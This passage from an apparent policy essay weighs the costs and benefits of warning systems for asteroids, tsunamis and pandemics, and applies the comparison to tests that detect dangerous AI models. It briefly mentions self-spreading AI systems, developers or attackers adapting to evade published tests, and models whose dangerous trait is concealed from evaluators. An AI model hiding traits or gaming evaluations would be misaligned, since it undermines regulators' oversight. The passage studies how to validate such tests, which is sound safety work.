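The team expected the remaining danger to cause an average of about 300 casualties a year from 2008, although more than half of these stood in for property damage from tsunamis. A survey costing $236 million to $397 million could find 90 per cent of the threatening objects larger than 140 metres within 20 years and reduce the average to fewer than 30 casualties a year. Under every central and high estimate of the hazard, the survey's benefits exceeded its costs in the first year of operation.

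That result would hold despite large errors in the estimates. At $1.6 million per casualty, ignoring discounting, even the $397 million survey would pay for itself over 20 years if it averted 12 or 13 casualties a year. The team expected it to avert about 270 a year once the catalogue was nearly complete. They assumed that people would deflect any object found on a collision course, and they left the cost of deflection out of the price of the survey. This omission probably matters little, because deflection would rarely be needed.

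The returns are lower at the margin. A one-metre telescope in Hawaii would cost $34.7 million and return 119 times that over ten years. One in low orbit would cost $222.8 million and return 20.7 times that. The extra $188 million buys only about $480 million of extra benefit, or 2.6 times its cost. The orbiting telescope is still worth buying, but its average return is about eight times the return on the extra spending. NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017) revisited the question.

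### Tsunamis and new diseases

Tsunami warnings start with an earthquake, but few earthquakes cause dangerous waves. Buoys connected to pressure sensors on the seabed can show whether a wave is coming. Jin and Lin, in *Managing tsunamis through early warning systems*, priced a network of three to five buoys for the South Pacific at between $246,000 and $795,000 a year.

The benefits were calculated for a regional economy of about $20 billion a year. If a destructive tsunami came once a century and the warning averted losses of 45 per cent of a year's output, the warning network would be worth $90 million a year. If one came every 500 years and the warning averted losses of 7 per cent, it would be worth $2.8 million a year. The percentages are the shares of annual output that the Maldives and Sri Lanka, respectively, lost in the 2004 tsunami. Using them as losses averted is generous, because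 a warning helps people reach high ground but doesn't protect most buildings.

Jin and Lin found only one scenario in which the buoys would cost more than they saved. It assumes that the independent countries, with half the region's output, buy the expensive version alone, that a tsunami comes once in 1,000 years, and that the warning averts losses equal to 1 per cent of output. The benefit would then be $100,000 a year. The buoys would break even if such tsunamis came about once in 126 years. This figure is useful because geologists can use traces of old tsunamis to judge whether they were that frequent.

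New pathogens fall between tsunamis and AI. Pandemics have happened several times since 1900, so they have a rough base rate, but tests designed for earlier pathogens may miss a new one. Suppose a severe pandemic would cost Britain £300 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, which makes the expected loss over ten years £60 billion. The government's £100 million laboratory for tracking biological threats would pay for itself if its warnings averted one six-hundredth of that loss.

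Such a low bar doesn't help the government choose which programme to fund, because almost any programme against pandemics could claim to clear it. It also doesn't account for whether the warnings would lead to action. If data collection, analysis, sharing and response each work 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works only 41 per cent of the time.

### What AI shares with these hazards

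| | Asteroids | Tsunamis | New pathogens | Catastrophes from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past disasters to count | Craters, and a census of objects | 5 to 21 damaging waves a decade worldwide | A few pandemics a century | None |
| Harmless cases of the same kind | Many near passes | Many small waves | Many small outbreaks | Incidents and laboratory demonstrations, perhaps |
| Knowledge linking small cases to large | Orbits and impact physics | Good for how waves travel, poor for how they start | Partial | Very little |
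| Reaction to being watched | None | None | Little, if natural | Developers and attackers may adapt |

AI disasters resemble tsunamis in their low probability, large losses and, sometimes, short notice. The 2004 tsunami reached Aceh, Indonesia, within 15 minutes of the earthquake, too soon for most warnings to help. An AI system that spreads by itself might leave as little time.

The missing recurrence rate is probably the most serious difference. Asteroids strike at a rate that hardly changes over a century, so astronomers can keep improving the same estimate. The risk from AI may change with every generation of models, so even a long record without incidents would reveal little about the next generation. The last row of the table also matters because an attacker, unlike an asteroid, can adapt to avoid a published test.

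Warning systems are easier to test for AI than for natural hazards. Researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times, and deliberately train a version with a dangerous trait, but they cannot stage an asteroid impact to test a telescope.

### False alarms and trust

With a prior of 0.1 per cent, test A raises about 125 false alarms for every true one. The test is still worthwhile on paper, because one true alarm prevents enough loss to offset 499 false ones. But tsunami warnings show how much harm a false alarm can do.

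Jin and Lin report that 75 per cent of tsunami warnings since 1948 have preceded waves that destroyed nothing. The *Honolulu Star-Advertiser* reports that an evacuation in 1986 cost Hawaii about $40 million and caused gridlock in Honolulu, although only small waves arrived. *Tsunamis*, a page by NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, cites a study of a hypothetical tsunami in California in which evacuation would cost $2.8 billion, about three times the $0.9 billion of property damage along the coast. The National Academies point out that needless evacuations can also cause deaths.

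The buoys first proved useful in November 2003, when they prevented one of these evacuations. They showed that a strong earthquake off Alaska had not produced a destructive wave, so officials cancelled the warning. The state estimated that this avoided $68 million in lost productivity. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) put the cost of developing and installing the buoys at about $10 million, so they had paid for themselves without a disaster. By 2011, three avoided evacuations had saved an estimated $200 million, according to NOAA.

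An AI institute could justify some of its tests in the same way. After a positive result from test A, the staged plan's $3 million human uplift study (study B) is worth $15.5 million to the regulator with $10 billion at stake. All of that value comes from avoiding needless safeguards, so the savings would appear in ordinary years, when no catastrophe was coming. But study B, like the buoys, must not dismiss a real danger, and nobody has measured how often it would.

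False alarms also make people less willing to respond. Suppose that each one makes officials 5 per cent less likely to act on the next. After 35 false alarms, test A would no longer be worth its $1 million price. At ten models a year, that would take about 35 years, and there is a 70 per cent chance that no dangerous model would have appeared by then. If the regulator checks every alarm with study B before acting, it would impose needless safeguards only about once in 50 years.

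Hawaii's experience suggests that explaining alarms to the public also matters. *Don't Be Complacent. These Alerts Aren't False Alarms* (2025), an opinion piece in Civil Beat, distinguishes the state's mistaken missile alert of 2018 from tsunami alerts that were reasonable given what the experts knew, even though little happened afterward. An institute could prepare the public for alarms like these by announcing in advance how many alarms it expects and how few are likely to be real.

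More precise warnings would reduce the cost of false alarms, but they can confuse people. Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025) reports that officials are still unsure whether to refine warnings so that fewer people have to leave. Residents now find their house on a map and either stay or go. Evacuation boundaries that change during an emergency would be more accurate but harder to follow. A regulator that replaced a single safeguards threshold with many alert levels would face the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of use.

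### Judging an indicator that has never had an event to detect

Suppose the regulator runs test A on ten models a year for ten years, again with a prior of 0.1 per cent. It will spend $100 million on tests and about $200 million on needless safeguards. There is a 90 per cent chance that no dangerous model will appear, in which case the $300 million will have prevented no harm. Averaged over all possible outcomes, however, the programme saves about $500 million after those costs.

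In those decades without an event, a working test would leave the same record as one that could never detect anything but raised just as many false alarms. The record therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the false-alarm rate but no information about the hit rate. A reviewer who judges the test by its record will see only its drawbacks, and is likely to cancel a good indicator or keep a useless one for the wrong reasons.

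People who monitor natural hazards get around this problem by testing their instruments on harmless cases. Astronomers can check how many known asteroids a telescope finds again. NOAA reports that its deep-ocean sensors had recorded more than 40 tsunamis by 2011, and that forecasts based on these data could predict flooding with 80 per cent accuracy. A sensor that measures small waves correctly will probably measure a large one correctly too, because the physics is the same.

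For AI, the nearest equivalent is to train some models to have the dangerous trait and see whether the test catches them. If it catches all of 30 such models, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the test catches at least 90 per cent of models of that kind. A trait that researchers add deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training or one that a developer has tried to hide. The institute could make the trial harder by having one team build the models, try to conceal the trait and mix them with ordinary models, while a second team runs the test without knowing which are which.
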